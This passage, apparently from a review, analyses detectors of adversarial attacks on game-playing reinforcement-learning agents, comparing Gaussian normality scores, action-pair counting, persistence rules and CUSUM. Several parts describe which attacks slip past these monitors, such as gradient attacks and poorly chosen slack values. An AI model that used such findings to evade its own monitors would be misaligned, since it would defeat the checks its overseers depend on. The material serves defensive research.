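Kazari and colleagues checked the average in four simulated tasks. The predicted values were −2, −2.5, −4.5 and −0.5, and the measured values were −2.010, −2.490, −4.441 and −0.508. They take the close match as support for the Gaussian approximation, but it is weaker support than it appears, because the first half of the proof, which derives the average, uses only the variance of each $x_k$. That half holds for a distribution of any shape, as long as the predicted mean and covariance are correct. Only the variance of the score depends on the distribution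 being Gaussian.

If a Gaussian fits an agent's normal actions badly, it can give an abnormal action a higher score than the normal ones. Suppose a teammate steers either fully left (−1) or fully right (+1), each half the time, and the observer cannot predict which. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Both normal actions score −0.5, exactly the predicted average. But if an attacker makes the teammate go straight ahead, which it never does in clean play, the score is 0, the highest possible. Only a test that also flags unusually high scores could detect this. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that a single Gaussian fits such cases badly and suggest that a centralised monitor might then be the better choice.

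### Where the Gaussian version does worse

For comparison, they adapted their 2023 detector to the same tasks by dividing each action dimension into three intervals. They reused the action attack and added two others. The random attack picks any possible action with equal probability. The gradient attack shifts the victim's intended action slightly toward actions that the victim itself estimates to be worse. All three attacks change the actions directly, so the experiment contains no perturbed observations. Each cell gives the AUC of the Gaussian version, then the discrete version.

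| Task (action dimensions) | Action attack | Random attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker (4) | 0.996 / 0.972 | 0.995 / 0.855 | 0.674 / 0.566 |
| Tag (5) | 0.993 / 0.948 | 0.843 / 0.893 | 0.653 / 0.858 |
| World Comm (9) | 0.995 / 0.821 | 0.677 / 0.713 | 0.884 / 0.913 |
| Pistonball (1) | 0.999 / 0.758 | 0.997 / 0.970 | 0.581 / 0.554 |

The Gaussian version is nearly perfect against the most damaging attack in every environment, while the discrete version falls to 0.758 in Pistonball, where ten pistons push a ball across the screen. With three intervals, a gentle push and a hard push in the same direction can count as the same action. The discrete version did better than the Gaussian against the other two attacks in Tag and World Comm, another chasing game. Kazari and colleagues attribute the result for the gradient attack to the small size of the changes. A slightly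 altered action stays close to the centre of the bell curve, but it may cross into the next interval, where the discrete version counts it as a different action.

They conclude that only attacks with a very limited effect on the team can escape detection. Their reward figures only partly support this. The gradient attack in Pistonball was detected with an AUC of 0.581 and reduced the team's reward by just 6%, which agrees with the claim. In World Comm, however, the random attack was detected with an AUC of 0.677 and reduced the reward by 19%, which they describe as negligible. In Multiwalker, where five robots carry a package together, the gradient attack lowered the average reward from −12.7 to −42.7, and the detector did only moderately better than guessing.

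Predicting the covariance matrix substantially improved detection. A simpler version of the detector treats the action dimensions as independent and predicts only a mean and a variance for each. Against the random attack, its AUC was 0.73 in Multiwalker, 0.53 in Tag and 0.55 in World Comm, compared with 0.99, 0.84 and 0.67 for the full version.

Suppose two joints of a robot almost always move together, with a correlation of 0.95, and each has a variance of 1. An attacker moves one joint by +1 and the other by −1. Each movement is ordinary by itself, so the independent version gives a score of −1, the clean average for two dimensions. The full version gives −20, because the joints almost never move in opposite directions. Random actions constantly break such correlations, and a detector that models each joint separately cannot detect when this happens.

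### What each detector needs

These detectors need far more clean data than pair counting.

| Detector | Clean data | What the monitor needs during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Pair counting (AD³) | 36 episodes | the agent's actions |
| Visual foresight | 1,000,000 frames per game | the agent's frames and actions, and a copy of its policy |
| Teammates, discrete actions | 20,000 episodes | the observer's own observations, and the teammate's actions |
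| Teammates, continuous actions | 5,000 to 20,000 episodes | the same |

The figure for AD³ includes 24 episodes for setting its threshold. A million frames at fifteen a second is more than eighteen hours of play, which is easy to collect in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot. Lin and colleagues also made their agents take random actions 30% of the time while recording. This gives the predictor more variety to learn from, but few operators would want to try it on real equipment.

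If all members of a ten-agent team watch each other, they need 90 predictors. In the continuous version, Kazari and colleagues found that all observers of the same teammate can share one predictor, which reduces the number to ten and hardly changes the AUC for the action attack. To share a predictor, the agents must have observations of the same size and broadly similar views of the task.

These detectors need that data, but they can find a wrong action even if the overall pattern of actions stays normal. For the agent that swaps up and down, visual foresight would produce a high anomaly score at every step where the policy clearly preferred one action, as long as the predicted frame was clean. A teammate with a good view of the ball would compute low normality scores for the agent at the same steps.

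A monitor seems to need to watch its teammates' actions even when it has its own observations. Kazari and colleagues also tested agents that looked only for anomalies in their own observations, on the theory that a misbehaving teammate would disturb what the others see. Against the action attack, these agents had an AUC of 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag.

Pair counting has the advantage when the attacker can reach the monitor's inputs, because it uses no images. Visual foresight is the most exposed because it uses the frames the attacker is altering. Teammates' predictions fall in between, and they remain sound as long as the attacker reaches only the victim, which may be realistic for robots with separate cameras. If the teammates all share one video feed, a single universal perturbation could distort every observer's expectations, and the team might then flag healthy members or miss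 the victim. Kazari and colleagues tested two victims at a time and still reached AUCs of at least 0.98, but those attacks changed the victims' actions and did not alter any agent's observations.

The same question applies to other detectors that judge actions in context. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) learns from normal episodes how good each action is in a given state, then flags poor choices. *PolicyGuard* (2026) scores pairs of states and actions in Pong and other games to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. If such a score is computed from the perturbed observation, a bad action may look good. An agent without teammates could avoid this problem with a second camera that serves only the monitor, although the attacker might find that camera too.

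## Why one anomalous action is not enough

Competent agents take odd actions fairly often even when they are not under attack. As a result, the simplest way to use any of these scores, raising an alarm the first time it passes a threshold, produces too many false alarms.

An agent can take an anomalous action by chance, without any attack. Many agents draw each action at random from the probabilities their policy gives, so an action with a 2% probability at each step comes up about once in fifty steps. Others nearly always take the action they rate highest but still make a small share of random moves, left over from training, where random moves help an agent find out what works. An agent may also reach a state that never came up in the recorded clean episodes, where the right action can look anomalous because the monitor has nothing to compare it with.

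Near-ties between actions are another cause, and probably a common one. While the ball in Pong is moving away from the paddle, the agent may rate two moves almost equally, and a trivial difference in the image can change which one it picks. Attackers have to account for near-ties too. Tekgul and Marchal computed their main universal perturbations only on "critical" states, in which the variance of the agent's preferences among its actions was at least the average for the recorded episode. In those states, the choice of action can significantly affect the rest of the game.

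A monitor also cannot assume that an odd action is an error. As Tekgul and Marchal note in their slides on the attack, a state in a game has no correct label, unlike a picture of a school bus. A single odd action is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and is often too harmless to justify stopping the game.

### Small error rates over many steps

Let the chance of an anomaly be 1% at every step of a clean episode, independently of the other steps. The chance of getting through 500 steps (33 seconds of Pong) without one is

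$$0.99^{500}\approx 0.007 .$$

A monitor that raises the alarm at a single anomaly would do so in 99% of clean episodes.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step, 39% of clean 500-step episodes contain a false alarm. Reducing that to 5% requires a per-step rate of about one in 10,000, which a defender would struggle to confirm. Tekgul and Marchal set their threshold with 24 clean episodes. If each lasted 500 steps, a rate that low would produce only about one false alarm across all of them. A threshold that strict would probably also miss most of the odd actions that an attack causes.

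Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise single-step alarms for a different reason. They studied detectors that look for conditions an agent did not meet in training, and found that earlier ones judged each step by its score alone. They partly blame the usual tests, which add independent noise at every step or make a constant change such as stronger gravity, but many real faults last and follow a pattern over time. The paper's example is a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which causes a series of systematic errors instead of random ones.

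To imitate faults that persist over time, Nasvytis and colleagues generated noise in which each value depends on earlier ones. In one version, each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a new random part. If the multiple is 0.95, values thirteen steps apart still have a correlation of about 0.5. The leading detectors failed to identify this noise. A universal perturbation resembles a smudge on a camera lens, since the same pattern distorts every frame. Each step may give only slight evidence of the attack, but the evidence accumulates as the attack continues.

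### Several anomalies in a row

A persistence rule ignores isolated anomalies and raises an alarm only when several occur in a row or make up a set share of the actions in a recent window.

For anomalies in a row, the mean wait for an alarm has a simple formula. Let $p$ be the chance of an anomaly at each step, independent of the other steps, and let $E_k$ be the mean number of steps until the first run of $k$ anomalies. The agent must first produce $k-1$ in a row, which takes $E_{k-1}$ steps on average. One more step then completes the run with probability $p$. With probability $1-p$ it breaks the run, and the whole wait starts again. Therefore

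$$E_k=E_{k-1}+1+(1-p)E_k ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k=\frac{E_{k-1}+1}{p} .$$

Starting from $E_0=0$, this gives $E_1=1/p$, then $E_2=1/p+1/p^2$, and so on. Adding up the series gives

$$E_k=\frac{p^{-k}-1}{1-p} .$$

Suppose an agent has two actions and switches between them on 10% of clean steps and 40% of attacked ones, and a monitor counts every switch as an anomaly. A single switch is very weak evidence of an attack, since one in ten clean steps also has one. A run of steps can give much stronger evidence, because switches occur four times as often under attack.

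| Switches in a row | Mean wait in clean play (steps) | Mean wait under attack (steps) | Chance of a false alarm in 500 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 110 | 8.8 | 99% |
| 3 | 1,110 | 24 | 36% |
| 4 | 11,110 | 63 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 111,110 | 161 | 0.4% |

Each additional switch in a row that the monitor requires before raising an alarm multiplies the average time between false alarms by about ten, but the average time to detect an attack by only 2.5 to 3.5. When the monitor requires four switches, it detects the attack after about four seconds of Pong on average and raises a false alarm about once every twelve minutes of clean play. When it requires five, detection takes about eleven seconds and a false alarm occurs about once every two hours.

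The clean wait is the average run length to false alarm, but waits vary a great deal and many are much shorter than the average. With a run of three, the average is 1,110 steps, more than twice the length of a 500-step episode, yet 36% of clean episodes of that length would still contain a false alarm. Waits also vary under attack. A run of five takes 161 steps on average, but about 4% of attacked episodes would reach step 500 without one, compared with almost none for a run of four.

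This rule suits perturbations applied at every step, because each step can extend a run of switches or start a new one. If the attacker perturbs only one step, making an agent that is moving up go down, the agent will usually go back up on the next. That makes two switches in a row, so a rule that requires three will usually miss it. An agent that takes one odd action by itself produces the same pattern, so any rule strict enough to ignore the agent's own oddities will also ignore a lone perturbation. Often this does no harm, but in the Pong game that Lin and colleagues described, one changed move was enough to lose the point.

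### A share of a window

Requiring an unbroken run of switches wastes evidence even when the attack is constant, because the two-action agent under attack still repeats its last move on 60% of steps, and every repeat resets the count to zero. A rule that tolerates some normal steps wastes less. Requiring three switches in a row gives a mean wait of 1,110 steps in clean play and 24 under attack. For four switches in the last five steps, the same kind of step-by-step calculation gives about 3,170 and 28, so the time between false alarms nearly triples while detection takes only four more steps.

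AD³ decides whether to raise an alarm using a window of $t_2$ steps and a setting called $r$, which appears to be the share of steps in the window at which the score must exceed the threshold. Tekgul and Marchal write that AD³ raises an alarm if the divergence "exceeds the threshold th by r% or more" during the window. Read literally, this makes $r$ a percentage margin above the threshold. But their values of $r$ range from 0.6 to 1.0, and a margin of around 1% would hardly matter. It would also leave the purpose of the window unclear. A share of 0.6 to 1.0 is a plausible setting and explains why AD³ needs a window.

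In Pong, $r$ is 0.9 and $t_2$ is 200, so on this reading an alarm requires at least 180 of the last 200 scores to be above the threshold. This rule would not work if it counted switches, because even the attacked agent switches on only 40% of steps. It can work for AD³ because each score summarises the whole episode so far. Once an attack pushes the score above the threshold, almost every later score is likely to stay there.

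If successive scores were independent, a window this long would make $r$ a sharp cut-off. An attack that put 95% of scores above the threshold would produce about 190 such scores in a window of 200, give or take three, and would set off the alarm almost every time the monitor checked a full window. An attack that put 85% above the threshold would produce about 170, give or take five, and would reach the 180 needed for an alarm in only about 3% of windows.

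The rule also limits how soon AD³ can raise an alarm. In Pong, the detector computes no scores during its 400-step warm-up and then needs 180 scores above the threshold, so the earliest possible alarm is at step 580, or 39 seconds into the game at fifteen decisions a second. If the window must be full before the rule applies, which Tekgul and Marchal do not specify, the earliest alarm is at step 600, or 40 seconds. An attack that starts after the warm-up can run for at least twelve seconds before the alarm, because 180 scores take that long to collect. In practice it would run longer, since the earlier clean steps keep the score low at first.

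These settings could not work in Breakout, where an attacked game can end after 112 steps, or about seven and a half seconds. For Breakout, Tekgul and Marchal used a 40-step window, with $r$ at 0.6 for one agent and 0.8 for another. After a 60-step warm-up, the detector needs 24 or 32 scores above the threshold to raise an alarm. The earliest possible alarm is at step 84 or 92, or at step 100 if the window must be full. In the shortest attacked games, that is 12 to 28 steps before the end.

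### Anomalies that come in clumps

The run-length formula assumes that an anomaly at one step doesn't change the chance of another at the next. This is true by construction in the two-action example, but real anomalies tend to cluster. For example, an unusual position in Pong lasts for several steps, and an agent that acts oddly at the first step may well act oddly at the others.

Even moderate clustering ruins the formula. As before, let anomalies occur on 10% of clean steps overall, but let each one have a 50% chance of leading straight to another. Call that chance $c$. To keep the overall rate at 10%, the chance of an anomaly after a normal step must fall to $a = 1/18$. From a normal step, the monitor waits $1/a$ steps on average for a run to begin, and the run reaches length $k$ with probability $c^{k-1}$. Including the steps spent on runs that fall short, the mean wait is

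$$\frac{1}{c^{\,k-1}}\left(\frac1a+\frac{1-c^{\,k-1}}{1-c}\right).$$

| Anomalies in a row | Clean wait if steps are independent | Clean wait if half of all anomalies lead to another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 110 | 38 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 78 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 158 |
| 5 | 111,110 | 318 |

Requiring one more anomaly now roughly doubles the average wait for a false alarm instead of multiplying it by ten. If an alarm requires five anomalies in a row, the formula that assumes independence predicts a false alarm every two hours of Pong, but one occurs about every 21 seconds. This 21-second wait is only about twice the mean wait for an alarm under attack in the earlier table.

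Scores from a running count cluster far more than this, because successive scores are based on almost the same data. By step 600, AD³'s table contains about 600 pairs, and each step adds one. In the two-action example, one more switch at that point raises the agent's switching rate from 10% to only 10.15%. Because the score changes so little between steps, a score above the threshold at one step will very probably be above it at the next.

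A rule that raises an alarm when 180 out of 200 scores are above the threshold can raise a false one in a clean game of the two-action agent. Suppose the threshold is 0.0021, the score that corresponds to a switching rate of 12%. By step 400 the agent would normally have switched about 40 times, but in this game it has switched 52 times by chance, and a count at least this extreme occurs in about 3% of clean games. The switching rate is now 13%, which puts the score above the threshold. The agent then switches at its usual rate of 10%, but the running rate takes about 200 steps to fall back to 12% (72 switches in 600 steps). The score stays above the threshold until then, so the rule raises an alarm even though the agent has been playing normally for twelve seconds.

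A single rare pair of actions can keep the anomaly score above the threshold for many steps. Once the pair has entered the table, it stays there until the episode ends. Its effect on the score shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so it falls by only about a third between steps 450 and 650. If the pair raises the score well above the threshold at step 450, the score may stay above it for the next 180 steps. A persistence rule is meant to discount isolated anomalies, but it would count this one at each of those 180 steps.

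The percentile used to set a threshold doesn't indicate how many false alarms to expect, because that also depends on whether the high scores are scattered or clustered. For one of their Freeway agents, Tekgul and Marchal set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from 24 clean episodes, and required 80% of the scores in a 200-step window to exceed it before raising an alarm. If the 5% of clean scores above the threshold were scattered independently, finding 160 of them in one window would be practically impossible. But 5% of 24 episodes is about as many steps as one whole episode, so all the high scores could have come from a single unusual game whose score stayed above the threshold throughout. That game would have raised a false alarm.

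The false alarms in Breakout also fit this explanation. The high anomaly scores early in an episode occur at consecutive steps, so requiring 24 or 32 out of 40 scores to be high gives little protection. A longer warm-up would help more than requiring a larger share of high scores, if the games lasted long enough.

A defender can make the scores closer to independent by computing each one from separate data. For example, the detector could fill a new table for every block of 100 pairs and require two anomalous blocks in a row. If 1% of clean blocks were anomalous and blocks were independent, the chance that two given consecutive clean blocks were both anomalous would be 1 in 10,000. This method delays detection by about 200 steps and, like a short sliding window, makes the scores noisier. Detectors that compare each action with a prediction produce scores that are closer to independent to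 begin with, because each score concerns a different action. Those scores can still cluster when the predictor is inaccurate throughout a particular situation.

### What counting leaves out

Factory engineers have used similar rules for decades. A control chart plots measurements from a production line, such as the weight of each packet, and the basic rule is to investigate any point more than three standard deviations from the average. If the measurements are independent and follow a bell curve, this gives a false alarm about once in 370 points. "Runs rules" add patterns that are suspicious even when no single point is. A common one is nine points in a row on the same side of the average.

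The run-length formula shows that the second rule detects a small, lasting shift in about half the time the three-standard-deviation rule takes, with fewer false alarms. A normal point is equally likely to fall on either side of the average, so nine in a row on one particular side takes 1,022 points on average, and nine in a row on the same side, whichever it is, takes 511. If the machine drifts so that the average rises by one standard deviation, the chance that a point falls above the old average increases to 84%. The formula then gives a mean wait of about 24 points, compared with about 44 for the three-standard-deviation rule.

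The ranking reverses for large shifts. If the average jumps by four standard deviations, the basic rule usually raises an alarm at the next point, while the runs rule always needs nine. Many factories use both rules, which reduces the time between false alarms to roughly 215 points.

A monitor of actions could combine rules in the same way, using a persistence rule to detect slight, lasting changes and a much stricter threshold to detect a single extreme score. But this only partly makes up for the main weakness of counting: it ignores how far each score lies beyond the threshold. An action with a predicted probability of one in a million counts the same as one that barely qualifies as an anomaly, and a score that falls just short is not counted at all.

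Nasvytis and colleagues avoid this by applying CUSUM to the scores themselves, keeping a running sum that raises an alarm when it grows too large. Their detector, DEXTER, looks for unusual statistical features in the sequence of observations, such as how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. They found that adding CUSUM significantly reduced the number of steps DEXTER needed to detect unfamiliar conditions.

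## Accumulating evidence: detection delay against false alarms

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from quickest change detection, a branch of statistics that studies how to monitor a stream of observations whose distribution may change at an unknown time. The aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change without raising too many before it. E. S. Page introduced CUSUM for quality control in 1954, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. When the monitored stream comes from an agent, the observations are its actions, or scores computed from them, and the change is the start of an attack.

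### How the sum works

CUSUM adds up the log-likelihood ratio of each observation. If $f_0(x)$ is the probability of observation $x$ in clean play and $f_1(x)$ is its probability under attack, this is

$$\ell(x)=\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} .$$

An observation's log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under attack to its probability in clean play. It is positive if the observation is more likely under attack and negative if it is more likely in clean play. The probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their log ratios add, and the sum measures the combined evidence.

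The agent with two actions switches between them on 10% of clean steps and 40% of attacked ones. A switch adds ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.386, and a repeat subtracts 0.405. Under attack, the average step adds 0.4 × 1.386 − 0.6 × 0.405 = 0.311, which is the KL divergence of the attacked pattern from the clean one. In clean play, the average step subtracts 0.226, the KL divergence in the other direction. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the log-likelihood ratio always has a negative average before the change and a positive one after it.

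A plain running sum would be slow to react to an attack that starts late. After 1,000 clean steps it would stand at about −226, and an attack would need some 727 steps just to bring it back to zero. Page's solution was to stop the sum from falling below zero:

$$W_t=\max\big(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ell(x_t)\big),\qquad W_0=0 .$$

The monitor raises the alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. Here are ten steps of the two-action agent:

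| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | switch | repeat | repeat | repeat | repeat | switch | switch | repeat | switch | switch |
| Sum | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 2.37 | 3.75 | 5.14 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes at step 10. A rule that requires three switches in a row would not have raised an alarm, because the repeat at step 8 broke the run. That repeat lowered the sum by only 0.405, from 2.77.

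The sum at any moment equals the largest total over all possible starting points. The monitor therefore works without being given the attack's start time, and it has to store only one number. The best estimate of that time is when the sum was last zero.

CUSUM amounts to running an older method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, over and over, starting again each time the evidence for an attack falls to zero. Wald's test decides between two distributions by adding up the same ratios as CUSUM until the total passes an upper or a lower threshold. With independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

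### How delay depends on the false alarm target

Raising the threshold $b$ lengthens both the average run length to false alarm and the detection delay. We can derive the size of each effect with two short arguments.

In clean play, the likelihood ratio itself (without the logarithm) has an average of exactly 1, because

$$\sum_x f_0(x)\,\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}=\sum_x f_1(x)=1 .$$

For the two-action agent, this is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. The product of the ratios over any number of independent clean steps also averages 1. Since the product is never negative, it has at most a 1 in $K$ chance of ever reaching $K$; a greater chance would push the average above 1. The sum reaches $b$ only if the product since the last reset reaches $e^b$, so each climb from zero has at most a 1 in $e^b$ chance of ending in a false alarm. A false alarm therefore takes at least $e^b$ climbs on average. Each climb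 lasts at least one step, so the average run length to false alarm is at least $e^b$.

Under attack, the sum rises by the KL divergence $D$ on an average step, so it reaches the threshold after about $b/D$ steps. To get an average run length of at least $\gamma$, the defender can set $b=\ln\gamma$, which gives

$$\text{detection delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D} .$$

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the same two relationships for CUSUM: the run length grows in proportion to $e^b$, and the delay is about $b/D$ for high thresholds.

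A tenfold increase in the run length adds only ln(10)/D steps to the delay, or 7.4 steps for the two-action agent. The delay depends far more on the strength of the attack. An attack that raises the switching rate to 20% instead of 40% reduces the divergence from 0.311 to 0.044. For a run length of 1,110 steps, this increases the delay from 23 steps (a second and a half of Pong) to about 158 (more than ten seconds).

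Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that for large $\gamma$ no other rule has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay. This is the average wait after the change, given the worst possible time for the change and the worst possible clean observations before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal. For any average run length, no other rule with the same run length has a shorter worst-case delay.

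These results assume that the observations are independent, that the monitor knows both distributions, and that the change is permanent. A perturbation applied at every step fits the last assumption well, but the first two rarely hold for an agent playing a game.

### Counting compared with adding

Rules that count consecutive anomalies are useful for comparison because their mean waiting times have exact formulas. Each row of this table compares the rules for the two-action agent at the same average run length.

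| Average run length in clean play | Switches in a row required | Delay when counting | Delay from ln γ / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,110 | 3 | 24 | 23 |
| 11,110 | 4 | 63 | 30 |
| 111,110 | 5 | 161 | 37 |

The counting rule and CUSUM have almost equal delays in the first row, but counting takes more than four times as long in the last. Requiring one more consecutive switch makes false alarms ten times rarer and the delay about 2.5 times longer, whereas CUSUM achieves the same reduction by adding 7.4 steps. To get only one false alarm in eight and a half days of Pong, a defender would need to require seven consecutive switches, and the delay would be 1,016 steps (68 seconds), compared with about 52 steps for CUSUM. The counting rule is so much slower because a single repeated action resets the count, and long runs of switches become very rare even under attack.

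The figures in the last column are approximations, and they are too high. They can be checked with an exact step-by-step calculation if the weights are rounded so that a switch adds 3 and a repeat subtracts 1. With a threshold of 11, this rounded version has an average run length of about 1,500 steps and a delay of 16. With a threshold of 20, the figures are about 148,000 and 31. So even in the first row of the table, CUSUM is a third faster than counting, with fewer false alarms.

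A formula from Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, explains most of the gap. They give exact results for a signal that varies continuously (Brownian motion). In terms of the divergence per unit of time, the average run length is $(e^b-b-1)/D$ and the delay is $(b-1+e^{-b})/D$. The run length is well above $e^b$ when $D$ is small, because climbs from zero then last many steps. For high thresholds, the two expressions combine to

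$$\text{detection delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma+\ln D-1}{D} .$$

With $D=0.311$, the extra terms take off seven steps at any run length. That brings 23 down to 16 and 37 down to 30.

Individual delays vary widely around these averages. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a signal whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500, a change too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM raised a false alarm at step 112. With a threshold of 2, it raised the alarm 60 steps after the change. That delay was, by chance, much shorter than average: the divergence is only 0.005, so the formula for continuous signals gives an average delay of about 227 steps at a threshold of 2.

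### When the assumptions fail

A defender rarely knows how an attack will change the agent's behaviour, so has to guess $f_1$. A wrong guess doesn't weaken the guarantee against false alarms, because the likelihood ratio averages 1 in clean play for any choice of $f_1$, but it can make the monitor detect the attack late or miss it. With weights chosen for a switching rate of 40%, the sum drifts up under attack only if the true rate exceeds about 23%. If the attack raises the rate to 20%, the sum still drifts down, and an alarm occurs only by chance.

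Underestimating the switch rate under attack does much less harm than overestimating it. With weights chosen for a rate of 20%, a switch adds 0.693 and a repeat subtracts 0.118. For a run length of 1,110, these weights detect an attack that raises the rate to 40% in about 34 steps, compared with 23 for weights chosen for 40%. They can also detect an attack that raises the rate to only 20%, in about 158 steps.

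Dependence between steps is a more serious problem because it undermines the guarantee. Suppose that 10% of clean steps are anomalies, as before, but each anomaly has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another. The version with whole-number weights and a threshold of 11 then has an average run length of about 126 steps instead of 1,500. A defender expecting a false alarm every 100 seconds of Pong would get one every eight or nine seconds. Clustering affects the counting rules similarly, so accumulating evidence does not solve the problem.

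Many monitors also add up a score that isn't a log-likelihood ratio, such as a prediction error. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) notes that the proofs of optimality apply only to the exact log-likelihood ratio, not to the substitute score it uses. Experiments are needed to show whether CUSUM still works well with another score.

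### A sum for each direction

In their 2025 paper on continuous actions, Kazari and colleagues apply CUSUM to the normality score, which compares a teammate's action with the most likely one. They have no model of the attack and so no $f_1$. What they do know is that the score's average in clean play is $-d/2$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions. If $z_t$ is the score at step $t$, they first convert it to standard deviations from the average,

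$$u_t=\frac{z_t+d/2}{\sqrt{d/2}} ,$$

and then keep two sums:

$$C^-_t=\max(0,\;C^-_{t-1}-u_t-w),\qquad C^+_t=\max(0,\;C^+_{t-1}+u_t-w) .$$

$C^-$ grows when the scores are lower than normal, and $C^+$ grows when they are higher. The observer classifies its teammate as compromised if either sum passes its threshold.

The monitor subtracts a constant slack, $w$, at every step. Without it, the average change in clean play would be zero, and each sum would tend to grow as chance fluctuations built up. After 100 independent clean steps, each sum would typically be around 8. With the slack, both sums drift back towards zero in clean play, but evidence of an attack builds up steadily only if the attack shifts the average score by more than $w$ standard deviations.

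A simple calculation suggests how to choose $w$. If $u_t$ followed a bell curve and an attack raised its average by $\delta$, the log-likelihood ratio would be

$$\delta u_t-\tfrac12\delta^2=\delta\,(u_t-\tfrac12\delta) .$$

Up to a constant factor, this is what $C^+$ adds when $w=\delta/2$. A slack of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation. Normality scores don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a guide.

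Kazari and colleagues chose the slack for each task, using 0.05 for Pistonball, 0.75 for Tag and 0.5 for the other two. The choice mattered most in Multiwalker. Against random actions, the AUC was 0.85 with no slack, 0.99 with a slack of 0.5 and 0.55 with a slack of 1. The AUC probably fell at 1 because the random actions shifted the average score by less than one standard deviation, so the slack cancelled the shift. Detection of the attack trained to minimise the team's reward depended less on the slack, with AUCs of 0.79, 0.99 and 0.98 at the same three settings. A defender with no examples of the attack could easily choose a slack that makes it hard to detect.

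The upward sum detects agents that are too predictable. A high normality score means that the teammate did almost exactly what the observer expected, but normal behaviour varies, so it is unusual for every action to lie at the centre of the predicted bell curve. For example, the teammate that normally steers fully left or fully right has a score of −0.5. When an attacker makes it go straight ahead, its score rises to 0, which is 0.71 standard deviations above the average. With a slack of 0.05, $C^+$ gains 0.66 at each step and passes a threshold of 5 after eight steps.

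Evidence builds up more slowly in this direction because the score cannot exceed zero, so an action can raise $C^+$ by at most $\sqrt{d/2}-w$, which is 0.91 in Multiwalker. Increases in $C^-$ have no such limit, and one very unexpected action can push it past the threshold.

### Sums and averages

The 2023 detector that Kazari and colleagues built for discrete actions instead averages the normality score over the last several steps, or over the whole episode so far, and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

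Averaging over the whole episode brings back the problem of attacks that start late. Let the score average $m_0$ in clean play and $m_1$ under attack, with the threshold $\beta$ between them. After $n$ clean steps, the running average reaches the threshold once the attack has lasted

$$k=n\,\frac{m_0-\beta}{\beta-m_1}$$

steps, leaving out random variation. If the clean average is −0.5, the attacked average −3 and the threshold −1, then $k=n/4$. The delay is 10 steps after 40 clean ones and 250 after 1,000. With CUSUM, the delay doesn't grow with the length of the clean period.

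In StarCraft II battles of ten units against ten, which last up to 150 steps, the 2023 detector averaged its scores over the whole episode. It detected attacks on a unit's actions or observations in fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false alarm rate per episode close to zero. When the attack began at a random moment in the first half of the battle, the average delay was around 20 steps or less. Kazari and colleagues attribute the longer delay for the attack on actions to the averaging, because the score drops sharply when the attack starts but the earlier clean scores mask the drop.

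Detection took up a larger share of the episode in Tag, which lasts only 25 steps, because the predictor's predictions are uncertain in the first few. The divergence in the delay formula is therefore tiny at first, and no method of accumulating evidence can make up for that.

A short window avoids the masking, but the average of a few scores is noisy. The defender therefore has to set a very low threshold to keep false alarms rare, and an attack takes longer to reach it. Kazari and colleagues found that short windows gave long detection delays in the StarCraft battle when they held the false alarm rate at 1%.

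In the 2025 paper, Kazari and colleagues made a more direct comparison by keeping the Gaussian normality score and replacing CUSUM with a window average. Against random actions, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.68 in Multiwalker and from 0.997 to 0.83 in Pistonball. Against the attack trained to minimise the reward, it fell by less than 0.03 in every task. The window average did slightly better than CUSUM against small changes to the victim's actions in two of the four tasks, but neither method detected them well. This is good evidence that CUSUM helps most when individual steps are only mildly suspicious. Some of the gain may come from CUSUM's upward sum, because the 2023 window rule flags only low averages.

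With CUSUM, Kazari and colleagues detected the most damaging attacks within five steps on average at a very low false alarm rate, and immediately in Multiwalker. The 2023 paper reported much longer delays, but it defined delay differently. It counted a missed attack as a delay lasting until the end of the episode, whereas the 2025 paper averages only over episodes in which the monitor raised the alarm. For example, if a monitor catches 60% of attacks after 4 steps and misses the rest, in episodes of 25 steps, its delay is 4 steps by the 2025 definition and 12.4 by the 2023 one. The difference is small for attacks that the monitor nearly always catches.

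### Several monitors watching one agent

When several teammates monitor the same agent, the team needs a rule for how many must raise an alarm before an attack counts as detected. Kazari and colleagues require only one, and mention that a team could instead wait for several. Requiring only one gives the fastest detection, but it lets a single compromised observer trigger a false alarm about a healthy teammate at any time.

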